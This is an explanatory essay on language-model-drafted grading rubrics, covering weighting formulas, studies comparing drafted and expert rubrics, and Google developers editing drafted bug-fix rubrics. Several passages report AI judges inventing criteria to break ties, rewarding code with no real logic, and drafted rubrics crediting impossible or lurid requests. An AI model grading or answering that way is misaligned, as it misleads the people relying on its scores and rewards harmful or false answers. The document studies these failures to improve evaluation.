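# AI-generated rubrics and who authors the standard of good work

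## What a rubric contains and which choices make it a standard

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading work, usually with a number or a scale of levels for each criterion. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays and lab reports. AI developers use them to grade the output of language models, and can use those grades to train other models. In both settings, a language model may now write the first draft of the rubric, and a person then decides what to do with it.

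According to Microsoft's documentation, a teacher preparing an assignment in Microsoft Teams can enter a title, a description, a grade level and some criteria, press a button, and receive a rubric grid with every cell filled in. For software developers reviewing automatic bug fixes at Google, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reads a bug report and the known fix, then drafts the requirements that any other fix must meet. A team training a model to answer medical questions might have 20,000 of them. For a collection of that size, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for every question.

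Suppose that all three click "accept" and change nothing. Whether a language model has then set the standard of good work in each case depends on what a standard consists of, and a good part of it may lie outside the text they accepted.

### The parts of a rubric

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, because medieval scribes opened each section of a manuscript with a large red letter. In the later twentieth century, specialists who scored school compositions borrowed the word for their scoring rules. James Popham, who tells this history in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), says a rubric has three parts. The criteria are the qualities that count, such as organisation, word choice and mechanics in an essay. Quality definitions describe each level of performance on a criterion. For example, full marks for mechanics might require an essay without mechanical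 errors. A scoring strategy turns the judgments into a result.

In *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, Ellison (2026) notes that educators and researchers still share no single definition of a rubric, and that some would not call a bare checklist a rubric. AI researchers use the term less strictly. For them, a criterion is one requirement, often a statement that a grader can mark as met or not met, and a weight is the number that sets how much the criterion counts in the total.

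The main division is between analytic and holistic rubrics. With an analytic rubric, the grader judges each criterion separately, then combines the judgments, usually by a formula. With a holistic rubric, the grader keeps all the criteria in mind and makes one overall judgment. According to Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the criteria frame the judgment from the start in analytic grading, whereas in holistic grading the grader forms an overall impression first and turns to the criteria when explaining it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add an "atomic" type, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

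Separate verdicts are useful because they show where a piece of work fell short. But Ellison points out that the designers of an analytic rubric must be able to spell out every way the work could succeed or fail. A holistic grader can still respond to a strength that nobody wrote down.

The grader can be a person or a language model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines a language-model judge as a language model that receives criteria or a rubric in its prompt and applies them to another model's output. These judges are faster and cost less than human graders, which matters when there are thousands of answers to score.

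Rubrics came into reinforcement learning because a computer cannot check the answers to some tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a score for each answer, called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored high. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the policy's answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Medical advice cannot be checked this way, so Gunjal and colleagues had a judge score the policy's answers against a rubric and used that score as the reward.

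### How verdicts become a score

The usual score for an analytic rubric is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the work meets, divided by the sum of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The division puts long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the same score with weights that already add up to 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

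In an invented example, a patient asks an online assistant about a cough that has lasted three weeks. The rubric has three criteria: the answer lists the warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 5), explains the likely causes (weight 3), and uses plain language (weight 2). One answer gives the warning signs in plain language but omits the causes, so it scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Another explains the causes in plain language but omits the warning signs, so it scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. Swapping the first two weights would reverse the two scores.

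| | Warning signs | Likely causes | Plain language | Score with weights 5, 3, 2 | Score with weights 3, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | met | not met | met | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rival answer | not met | met | met | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The winner has changed, although both answers, the wording of every criterion and all six verdicts are the same. Both answers meet the third criterion, so its weight cannot affect the ranking. The winner depends only on whether warning signs get more weight than causes, which is a medical question and arguably also a moral one.

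For this reason, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats weights as a claim about relative importance that experts can test. One of its measures is the largest share of the score an answer can keep after failing a single core criterion and meeting all the others. If the warning signs are the only core criterion in the cough rubric, this share is 0.5 with the original weights and 0.7 after the swap. After the swap, an answer that never tells the patient when to see a doctor could still get 70% of the credit.

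Numerical weights can also be set at a different stage from the ranking. Gunjal and colleagues had the drafting model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). For the version of their method that uses the formula, the researchers then set the labels' weights themselves, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Suppose the three cough criteria were labelled Essential, Important and Optional. An answer that met only the Essential criterion would score 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, and an answer that met only the other two would also score (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. If the researchers had set Essential at 2.0, the same labels would have given the first answer two thirds and the second one third.

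The same error can also lower a score by different amounts, depending on how the rubric handles it. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit by avoiding it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, also allows negative weights, which subtract from the score and stay out of the denominator. The cough rubric could prohibit recommending leftover antibiotics, with a weight of 4. If the first answer broke this rule, it would score 7 / 14 = 0.5 with the positive phrasing and (7 − 4) / 10 = 0.3 with the negative weight.

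Some rubrics don't add up points. The sample rubric in Shi and colleagues' paper, for a bug in which a program reads a variable before it has a value, lists four requirements and states that a correct fix must satisfy them all. The judge returns "valid" or "invalid", so a fix that meets three of the four is invalid, though it would score 0.75 under equal weights.

### The choices behind a grade

Sadler reserves "standard" for a level of quality and "criterion" for a property of the work. A wider sense of "standard" fits the question of authorship better. In this sense, the standard is whatever actually separates good work from bad in a grading process, including the criteria, their weights and how graders apply them. Someone has to make at least five choices to set it: which criteria the rubric lists, how it words them, how they combine into a result, what happens in unclear cases, and who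 may revise or reject the rubric.

Much of a rubric's effect comes from what it leaves out. Sadler observes that published rubrics for written assignments commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, while one pool compiled from such lists held more than 50, and that selecting some criteria excludes the others. The cough rubric has no criterion for asking whether the patient smokes, so an answer that includes the question gets no credit for it, however sensible a doctor would find it. When a draft rubric lacks a requirement that people would have wanted, they can easily accept the omission without noticing, because there is nothing on the page to disagree with.

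The wording of a criterion can change who passes even when everyone agrees on its topic. "Uses plain language" might forbid medical terms or merely require an explanation of each. The third requirement in the rubric from Shi and colleagues is that the programmer give the variable its value at the point where the code defines it. A programmer could also fix the error by setting the value in a constructor, the routine that builds the object, but would fail this requirement. A developer has to decide whether it is a proper demand for robust code or an accident of how the known fix was written. Sadler adds that teachers interpret the same criterion differently, and that one teacher may interpret it differently from one context to the next. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that wording, formatting and the required form of the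 reply can affect the score a language-model judge gives.

Unclear cases need their own rules. *Autorubric* lets a judge return "cannot assess" for a criterion, and the person who configures the software chooses how that affects the score. Suppose the first cough answer links to a page about likely causes that the judge cannot open. If the software skips the criterion, the answer scores 7 / 7, or 1.0. If the criterion counts as zero, the score is 0.7, and with half credit it is 0.85. This choice does not appear in the rubric. Many rubrics also lack guidance on what to do when two criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity do, so the grader or judge settles the trade-off alone.

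The fifth choice is how much power a reviewer has over the other four. An editor can change a drafted rubric before anyone uses it, even if they leave it unchanged, while an approver can only accept or reject it. At Google, the editor is a developer who corrects the draft, removes requirements that fit the known fix too closely, adds missing ones and writes down the reasons. A second developer then reviews and confirms the edits. Teachers using Microsoft Teams are also editors, because they can delete rows, rewrite headings or have the AI fill in a row again. Microsoft's training material, *Best practices for responsible AI use*, tells them to treat generated content as a starting point and to read a generated rubric carefully before using it.

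### Who holds which choice

In each of the three cases the choices fall to different people and systems.

| Choice | Teacher in Microsoft Teams | Bug fixes at Google | Training on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criteria | The teacher, with AI suggestions on request | The drafting model, inside a template that researchers designed; developers add and remove | The drafting model, working from a reference answer |
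| Wording | The drafting model fills the cells; the teacher may rewrite them | The drafting model, then a developer | The drafting model |
| Combination | The teacher, who may switch on points and set percentages | A fixed rule: a valid fix meets every requirement | The drafting model picks labels; researchers set their values |
| Unclear cases | The teacher, while grading | The judge | The judge |
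| Revision | The teacher | Two developers | Nobody rubric by rubric; the drafts go straight into training |

None of the rubrics in the three columns therefore has a single author. The drafting model wrote most of the words in all three, but it does not set the percentages in the teacher's grid, and in the training case the researchers assign numerical values to its labels. Whoever wrote the reference answer, a known good answer that the drafting model receives along with the question, also shaped the criteria without ever seeing the rubric.

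A different person or model can also take over a choice without changing the rubric's text. Gunjal and colleagues tried a second version of their method, in which the judge receives all the criteria with their labels and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The drafting model still writes the rubrics, but the judge now weighs the criteria, replacing the researchers' fixed values of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A reader couldn't tell from the rubric alone which version was in use. Shan and Shao's formal description of such systems has separate symbols for the policy, the rubric generator, the judge and the rule that combines the verdicts, so a team can replace any one of them and keep the rest.

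Sadler listed several ways for a class to arrive at its criteria (the teacher prescribes them, teacher and students negotiate them, or the students write their own) but treated the differences as unimportant to the analysis. That was reasonable for an article about whether preset criteria can capture quality at all, but it is less reasonable once a model can supply the list. One teacher may type all the criteria into a grid in Microsoft Teams, while another may accept the same grid with every criterion taken from the AI's suggestions. Even if the two rubrics match word for word, the second teacher has left the choice of criteria to the model.

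## How language models draft rubrics and how the drafts differ from experts' own

A language model that drafts a rubric rarely works from the task alone. Somebody has written a prompt describing what a rubric should look like, and may also have supplied a good answer, some sample answers, or rubrics that people wrote for similar tasks. The draft can pick up strengths and mistakes from any of these.

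### From a prompt to a weighted list

Gunjal and colleagues published the prompts they used to generate rubrics. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each medical question with a reference answer, and used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for a second set of about 20,000 science questions. The model writes 7 to 20 items for each question, depending on its complexity. Each item needs a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. An Essential item is a fact or safety check without which the answer is invalid, and it has a weight of 5. Important items get 3 or 4, Optional items 1 or 2, and Pitfalls −1 or −2. Every item must be self-contained, so that someone without medical training could check it without looking anything up.

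The drafts mostly stayed near the lower limit, with an average of 7.5 items per question. About 31% of the medical items were Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls.

One published example asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) to get 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. GPT-4o's rubric has seven items, and the two marked Essential are the formula and the dose of about 150, both taken from the reference answer. The dose is one writer's clinical judgment, but the rubric makes it a requirement, so a specialist who preferred 250 would probably fail that item, whatever the reasons.

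The writer of a reference answer need not be a doctor. Gunjal and colleagues treat reference answers as a stand-in for expert supervision, but say that either experts or stronger language models may have written them. If a model wrote the answer, that answer becomes the standard through a rubric that another model bases on it, and the people involved are those who chose the dataset and wrote the prompt.

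A reference answer can also contain too little to guide the draft. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a slip for emulsifiers) could affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model still had to write at least seven rubric items, so most of them come from the question or from its own knowledge of chemistry. One item, labeled Important with a weight of 4, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers change solubility. The rubric therefore repeats the slip, and an answer that pointed out the mistake without explaining any effect on solubility could lose credit.

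### What people still supply

Chen and colleagues sort drafting methods by where the criteria come from. Some methods give the model only the task. Others add sample answers, often a better and a worse one, and ask the model what separates them. A third group draws on outside documents, such as academic surveys or court judgments. In each case, people have usually done some of the work by writing the question, deciding which sample was better, or producing the documents. The drafting model has to invent more of the standard when a method uses less of this human work.

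Labelled sample answers can correct a draft rubric in ways its author would not have foreseen. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Anthropic's Opus model drafted checks for reports on weaknesses in test environments, using only an inventory of each environment. It then received 36 reports labelled correct or flawed, with a judge's verdicts on them, and revised its rubric once. The labels showed that advice on fixing a weakness was optional. The model also added a check on whether the report covered every other real weakness in the inventory.

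Existing rubrics are the richest input because they show how experts worded and weighted their criteria. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) uses rubrics from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. For each new conversation, a search model finds the 20 most similar conversations in a training set. The program puts those conversations and their physicians' rubrics into the prompt. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, then writes a rubric for the new conversation, with positive points for good behaviour and negative points for faults.

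Dhole and Agichtein compared these drafts with plain drafts made from the conversation alone. At one threshold of similarity, the plain drafts missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, while the drafts made with retrieval missed 41%. Retrieval also reduced the share of drafted items that resembled none of the physicians' criteria from 56% to 42%, but it made the drafts more repetitive. The researchers also trained the model directly on physicians' rubrics. This made its wording more like the physicians', but a judge rated its criteria as less similar in meaning to theirs than the criteria in the plain drafts.

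In one of their examples, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives 7 points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and not to push it back in, and subtracts 10 for suggesting manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The plain draft gives credit for advising an immediate transfer and listing warning signs, which is sensible but generic. The draft with retrieval has more on transport and on monitoring mother and baby, but neither draft mentions the cord. Four of the retrieval draft's twelve items concern the transfer, so an answer that omitted it would lose credit several times.

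The plain draft has a more basic fault. Five of its items carry positive points, which add up to 17. The other five carry negative points, which also add up to 17, but the model worded all five as good behaviour, for instance not downplaying the urgency. Dhole and Agichtein's judge adds up the points of every item that an answer satisfies and divides by the positive total. An answer that did everything right would satisfy all ten items and score

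$$\frac{17 - 17}{17} = 0$$

Mistakes like this may explain much of a strange result in the same study. Physicians' answers scored 0.366 on average under the physicians' rubrics but −0.035 under the plain drafts. They averaged 0.408 under the drafts written with retrieval, although the one in the labour example still has one reversed item, worth −10. Gunjal and colleagues' examples are similarly inconsistent. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault, while the one in the boric acid rubric describes avoiding a fault, so the two need opposite signs. An editor who checked only whether each criterion sounded reasonable would miss such errors.

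Some procedures filter a draft before anyone uses it. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks broad criteria into finer ones and then filters the result. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter as removing criteria that overlap or conflict, and flagging those whose verdicts come out inverted in a check against a weak reference model. *Prosa*, which tests language models on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, borrows the drafting prompt but filters using several judges and a ranking of 16 models. Such filters seem to assume that stronger models usually give better answers. That is fair on average, but it could lead a filter to discard a criterion that strong models fail and weak ones pass, even when the criterion identifies a real fault in the strong models.

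### Drafts against human rubrics on hard cases

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences matter to a judge. The researchers took pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already marked one answer as better, and kept 1,147 difficult pairs. A pair could qualify if its instruction contained several requirements, stated or unstated. It could also qualify if the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Finally, a pair could qualify if judge models' written assessments of it contained at least two distinct fallacies.

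Nine annotators, including practitioners and doctoral students, then wrote rubrics of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. They saw the instruction but neither answer, so they could not fit the criteria to the answer they liked. Two annotators worked independently on each instruction. A senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing any that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential.

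Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had drafted from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the answer people had preferred, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-drafted rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
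| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

A self-drafted rubric helped every judge, though often by only two or three points. Replacing it with the human rubric added 22 to 28 points. The judge and its instructions stayed the same, so the difference has to come from the rubric.

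Zhang and colleagues also had two annotators judge 100 of the pairs. The annotators were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics drafted by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with the drafted ones. Even careful human graders could not make up for a draft's flaws while following it. The study did not have people judge without a rubric, so some of the 92% may reflect the annotators' own judgment.

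A drafted rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asked for Java code that converts any query from SQL, a common database language, into one for the database MongoDB, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". Under the human rubric, a good answer has to admit that this is unrealistic, say which kinds of query it will cover, and provide code for those. The drafted rubric made "all the cases" a requirement and added a specific software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. One answer was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything, and the other explained the problem and offered a limited version. People preferred the second answer, but the judge with the drafted rubric preferred the first.

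In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The drafted rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that guesses 3% and calculates correctly scores higher than one that asks. In both cases the drafted rubric takes the question as given, much as o3-mini took the immulcifiers as given.

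The same tendency lowers scores most on safety. When the right answer was usually a refusal, judges scored between 25% and 39%, well below chance, with rubrics they had drafted themselves, and around 90% with human rubrics. When a user requested a lurid description of a real celebrity, the drafted rubric checked whether the answer contained the details the user wanted.

### What the drafts miss and what they add

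Zhang and colleagues compared the drafts with the human rubrics item by item to find out why the drafts did so badly. They counted two items as a match only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers. A language model did the matching and agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200 items. The table covers five drafting methods.

| Drafting method | Average number of items | Human criteria found | Drafted items that match no human criterion |
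|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval covered the largest share of what the annotators had asked for, but still missed nearly half. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead to starting from broad criteria that people chose.

The researchers call the last column a hallucination rate, which is too harsh a name. Most human rubrics in the benchmark have between four and six items. If an expert wrote five items and a model wrote 15, and five of the model's items each matched a different one of the expert's, the other ten, or 67%, would still be unmatched. OpenRubric's 72.6% is not far above that. A drafted item could also count as unmatched even if it matched something one expert had wanted, because the reviewer kept only criteria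 on which two annotators agreed.

In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the necessity of individual criteria from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of drafted items and 10.1% of human ones, with average ratings of 3.68 and 3.83. The rater was a language model and may miss the same flaws as the drafting models, but if most of the unmatched items were worthless, the gap would probably be much wider. The drafts also had more extremely rigid items, which demand an exact format or phrase (12.8% against 7.7%), and the strictness of drafted items was less closely related to their necessity than in the human rubrics.

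The omissions are therefore the more serious problem, and more computation did not fix them. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57% regardless of the number sampled. Having the models revise their drafts changed the results by about a point at most. Generating more criteria of the same kind won't help much if none of them covers whether the task is possible. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two randomly chosen items from each human rubric, far more than with a complete draft of its own.

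Even with the human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of pairs, and Zhang and colleagues describe several ways judges misapplied good criteria. In one case, the judge found that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers failed the requirement to name a real National Football League quarterback, and the judge decided by counting how many of the other items each had met. When two answers satisfied every item, a judge made up another to break the tie. On another pair of answers to the SQL request, a judge treated compiling as the central requirement and chose code whose conversion logic consisted only of comments.

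In some of these errors, the judge simply didn't follow the rubric. Others arose because the rubrics had no weights and no rule for ties, so the judge had to supply them. The researchers suggest marking which requirements are binding, which would return that choice to the rubric's author.

### How fair a test it was

*RubricBench* tests judges on pairs of answers chosen to be hard. A pair could be included because judge models reasoned badly about it, or because the worse answer had the surface qualities that judges tend to favour. This selection helps explain why two judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The gap between drafted and human rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

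The prompts may also explain part of the gap. OpenRubric, the highest-scoring self-drafting method in the main comparison, prompts the model for a checklist to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the instruction. A model that applies this wording literally will reward compliance with an impossible or indecent request. The annotators had broader guidelines, which included an instruction to infer unstated requirements and listed safety as a possible type of criterion. But the other drafting methods used different prompts and also did badly on safety, so the wording of one prompt can't be the whole explanation.

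A deeper objection is that the human rubrics are both compared with the AI drafts and used as the standard for judging them, even though expert rubrics have faults of their own. Aich and colleagues examined the weights in 48 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks, and concluded that 10 of them ranked their criteria backwards, giving more credit for what mattered less. This evidence, too, is weaker than it sounds, because the "expert panel" that decided what mattered consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5.

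The objection has limited force against the accuracy results, however. The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, and the preferences came from existing datasets. Agreement between the two is evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, even if the annotators and the people who gave the preferences had similar tastes. The objection is much stronger against the item-by-item comparison, which treats the human rubric as correct by definition.

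### Similar rankings, different scores

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of drafted rubrics, at least at first. The study collected 282 questions that patients and relatives had put to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, wrote rubrics for the questions, containing 3,130 criteria in all. GPT-5 then wrote its own rubrics, working from the same guidelines as the fellows and, like them, from a set of sample answers. The researchers scored 22 language models under both sets of rubrics.

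The rankings were nearly the same under both sets of rubrics, with 18 of the 22 models moving by one place or not at all. The top model did change, from OpenAI's o3 under the fellows' rubrics (82.3%) to Grok-4 under GPT-5's. Scores were 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics, and Grok-4's rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. A hospital could have used either set for a rough ranking, but it would have got quite different answers about whether Grok-4 was good enough for patients.

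Scores may have been higher with the drafted rubrics because GPT-5, which wrote them, was also the benchmark's judge. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in *ProfBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks, in which a model gave inflated estimates of quality when it scored with rubrics it had written. GPT-5 might also have listed points that language models usually make, so other models' answers would include them too.

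But AI models also influenced the fellows' rubrics. For each question, two fellows wrote rubrics after seeing answers from four models. Two AI graders applied each rubric, and if their scores differed by more than 20 points, a third model reworded it. A model then merged the two fellows' rubrics, and a third fellow decided which items to keep and how many points to give each.

The rewording could change what a criterion required. One fellow had written, for 10 points, that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in pancreatic or any other cancer. One grader gave no points to an answer that failed to say so, while another gave all 10 because the answer did not support the treatment. A model reworded the criterion to say that the answer "should explicitly state" that the benefit is unproven, which settled the disagreement in favour of the stricter grader, although a fellow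 could have reversed the change later. The study therefore compares a rubric drafted entirely by a model with a human rubric edited by AI. When two fellows graded the same answers, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.518.

*GenRubric* (2026) reports much weaker agreement on rankings. It covers 700 questions with expert rubrics in healthcare, finance, law and research, each with answers from eight models. When Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from early 2026, drafted the rubrics, the resulting rankings of the answers correlated at only 0.29 with the experts' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

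The two results are compatible because they concern different rankings. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their average over 282 questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. *GenRubric* ranks the answers to one question at a time. A drafted rubric can be good enough to compare models across a benchmark and still misrank the answers to a particular question. A teacher grading one essay depends on accuracy for individual answers, as does a training system that rewards a model for each answer.

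### Newer models and the cases where drafts do well

Poorly drafted rubrics can make a judge less accurate. Chen and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 55.6% of cases, and in 42.9% when given rubrics from a simple prompt. But on the harder pairs of *RubricBench*, every judge did better with a self-drafted rubric than with none. Whether a drafted rubric does harm probably depends on the drafting model, the prompt and the kind of question.

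More recent results on JudgeBench are considerably better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests a method in which several AI agents revise a rubric for a single question, using pairs of answers they generate themselves. The researchers tried it with four drafting models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) and kept the small GPT-4.1-mini as the final judge. The revised rubrics led to accuracies between 64% and 86%. Going by the improvements the paper reports, rubrics drafted directly by the same models would have reached about 61% to 79%. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the four, had the lowest score.

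Better models and procedures can evidently improve drafting a good deal, at least where an answer is objectively right or wrong, because a model that can solve the problem can write the solution into the rubric. It is less clear that they help with unstated requirements, such as noticing that a request is impossible. In *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Pro gained 22 points from human rubrics, compared with 27 for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Qwen3.5-397B did well on JudgeBench, but its rubrics agreed only weakly with the experts' in *GenRubric*. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these.

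Drafts can also match human rubrics when the model has good material to work from. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics drafted from medical reference answers worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics, and that leaving out the reference answers made the results worse. This is some of the best evidence in favour of drafting, but it also shows the value of the human work in the references.

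Theechoice of drafting model also affects the rubric. Chen and colleagues cite a finding from *GER-Eval* (Siro and colleagues, 2026) that a single model's rubrics are consistent with one another, while those of different models diverge. A school or company that switches drafting models could therefore change its standard without meaning to. Changing the rubric can greatly affect results. When *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested several rubrics on 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to about 96%, depending on what the checks asked for. Replacing the judge usually changed that share by only a few percentage points.

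### When a model elaborates on human criteria

A model can also change a standard without proposing new criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long research reports, with 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The researchers tested two ways of making the criteria clearer to a judge. They either added a few short examples to each criterion or had a language model rewrite it with extra qualifications and examples.

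The researchers measured the judge's agreement with human graders using an F1 score, which is 1 when agreement is complete. The short examples raised agreement slightly, for instance from 0.733 to 0.760 on reports by Google's Gemini. The model's rewriting lowered it from 0.760 to 0.564, and agreement fell by similar amounts on reports from OpenAI and Perplexity. The researchers think the additional wording changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. An editor might easily have preferred the longer version because it looks more precise.

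Sharma and colleagues did not start from model-drafted rubrics because they worried about anchoring, in which people who only check a model's rubric might stay too close to it. Instead, one person wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. These "experts" had a strong background in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in them. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task.

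## What people change when they edit or approve a draft

Shi and colleagues at Google had a model write the first drafts, whereas Sharma and colleagues did not use models at that stage. Developers corrected the model's drafts and wrote down a reason for every edit, so the record of their editing is unusually detailed.

### Three raters, three rubrics

Shi and colleagues first tested how well developers agree on what counts as a valid fix. Their bugs came from Google's sanitizers, tools that catch errors such as reading a variable before it has a value. A repair program had produced 52 fixes for five of these bugs. All 52 made the failing test pass, but a fix can do that by hiding the symptom. Three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for every bug, using the bug report and the known fix, and marked the 52 fixes valid or invalid. Each also marked all 52 with a colleague's rubric.

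The researchers measured agreement beyond chance with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "valid". If two raters each call half the fixes valid, they will agree on about 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters.

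| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three raters, each using their own rubric | 0.31 |
| Pairs of raters, each using their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One rater, using their own rubric and then a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Pairs of raters, both using a rubric that one of them wrote | 0.53 to 0.84 |

The raters agreed poorly when they used their own rubrics, with a kappa of 0.31. If each had called half the fixes valid, that would mean any two raters agreed on about 66% of them. They disagreed about what had caused a bug, whether a fix could include unnecessary changes, and how much qualities other than correct behaviour should matter. Sometimes they disagreed because a rater had misunderstood the code.

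When raters switched to a colleague's rubric, their verdicts matched their own other verdicts hardly better than they matched other people's. Agreement was considerably better between two raters who shared a rubric. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on the rubric and less on who applied it. The study was small, though, with about ten fixes per bug, so a requirement that only one rater included could have changed ten verdicts at once.

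The three raters then reviewed their disagreements and designed a template for future rubrics, with sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. When three new raters marked the same 52 fixes with rubrics in this format, their kappa was 0.66.

### What the developers cut

For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the template for 50 bugs, using each bug report and its known fix. Six of the researchers took the role of the developers who edit and confirm the drafts. They changed 44 drafts and accepted the other six unchanged.

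The researchers measured the size of each change by its edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the draft makes long and short rubrics comparable:

$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(r,\ r_{\text{gold}})}{\text{length}(r)}$$

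where $r$ is the draft and $r_{\text{gold}}$ is the edited rubric. The median draft had 2,004 characters. The median edit distance was 276 characters, and the median normalised distance was 0.14, or 14% of the draft. The highest was 0.7, and no draft needed a complete rewrite.

Developers mostly cut material when they edited. They deleted something from 39 rubrics, reworded something in 14 and added something to only 3. (A rubric can count in more than one group.) They also explained in writing what they were trying to achieve.

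| Reason for the edit | Rubrics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing needless constraints | 31 | Requiring extra tests or comments |
| Making the rubric fit the known fix less closely | 10 | Accepting a correct fix that takes another route |
| Correcting errors | 9 | A wrong diagnosis of the bug's cause |
| Adjusting the scope | 6 | Stating which files a fix may change |
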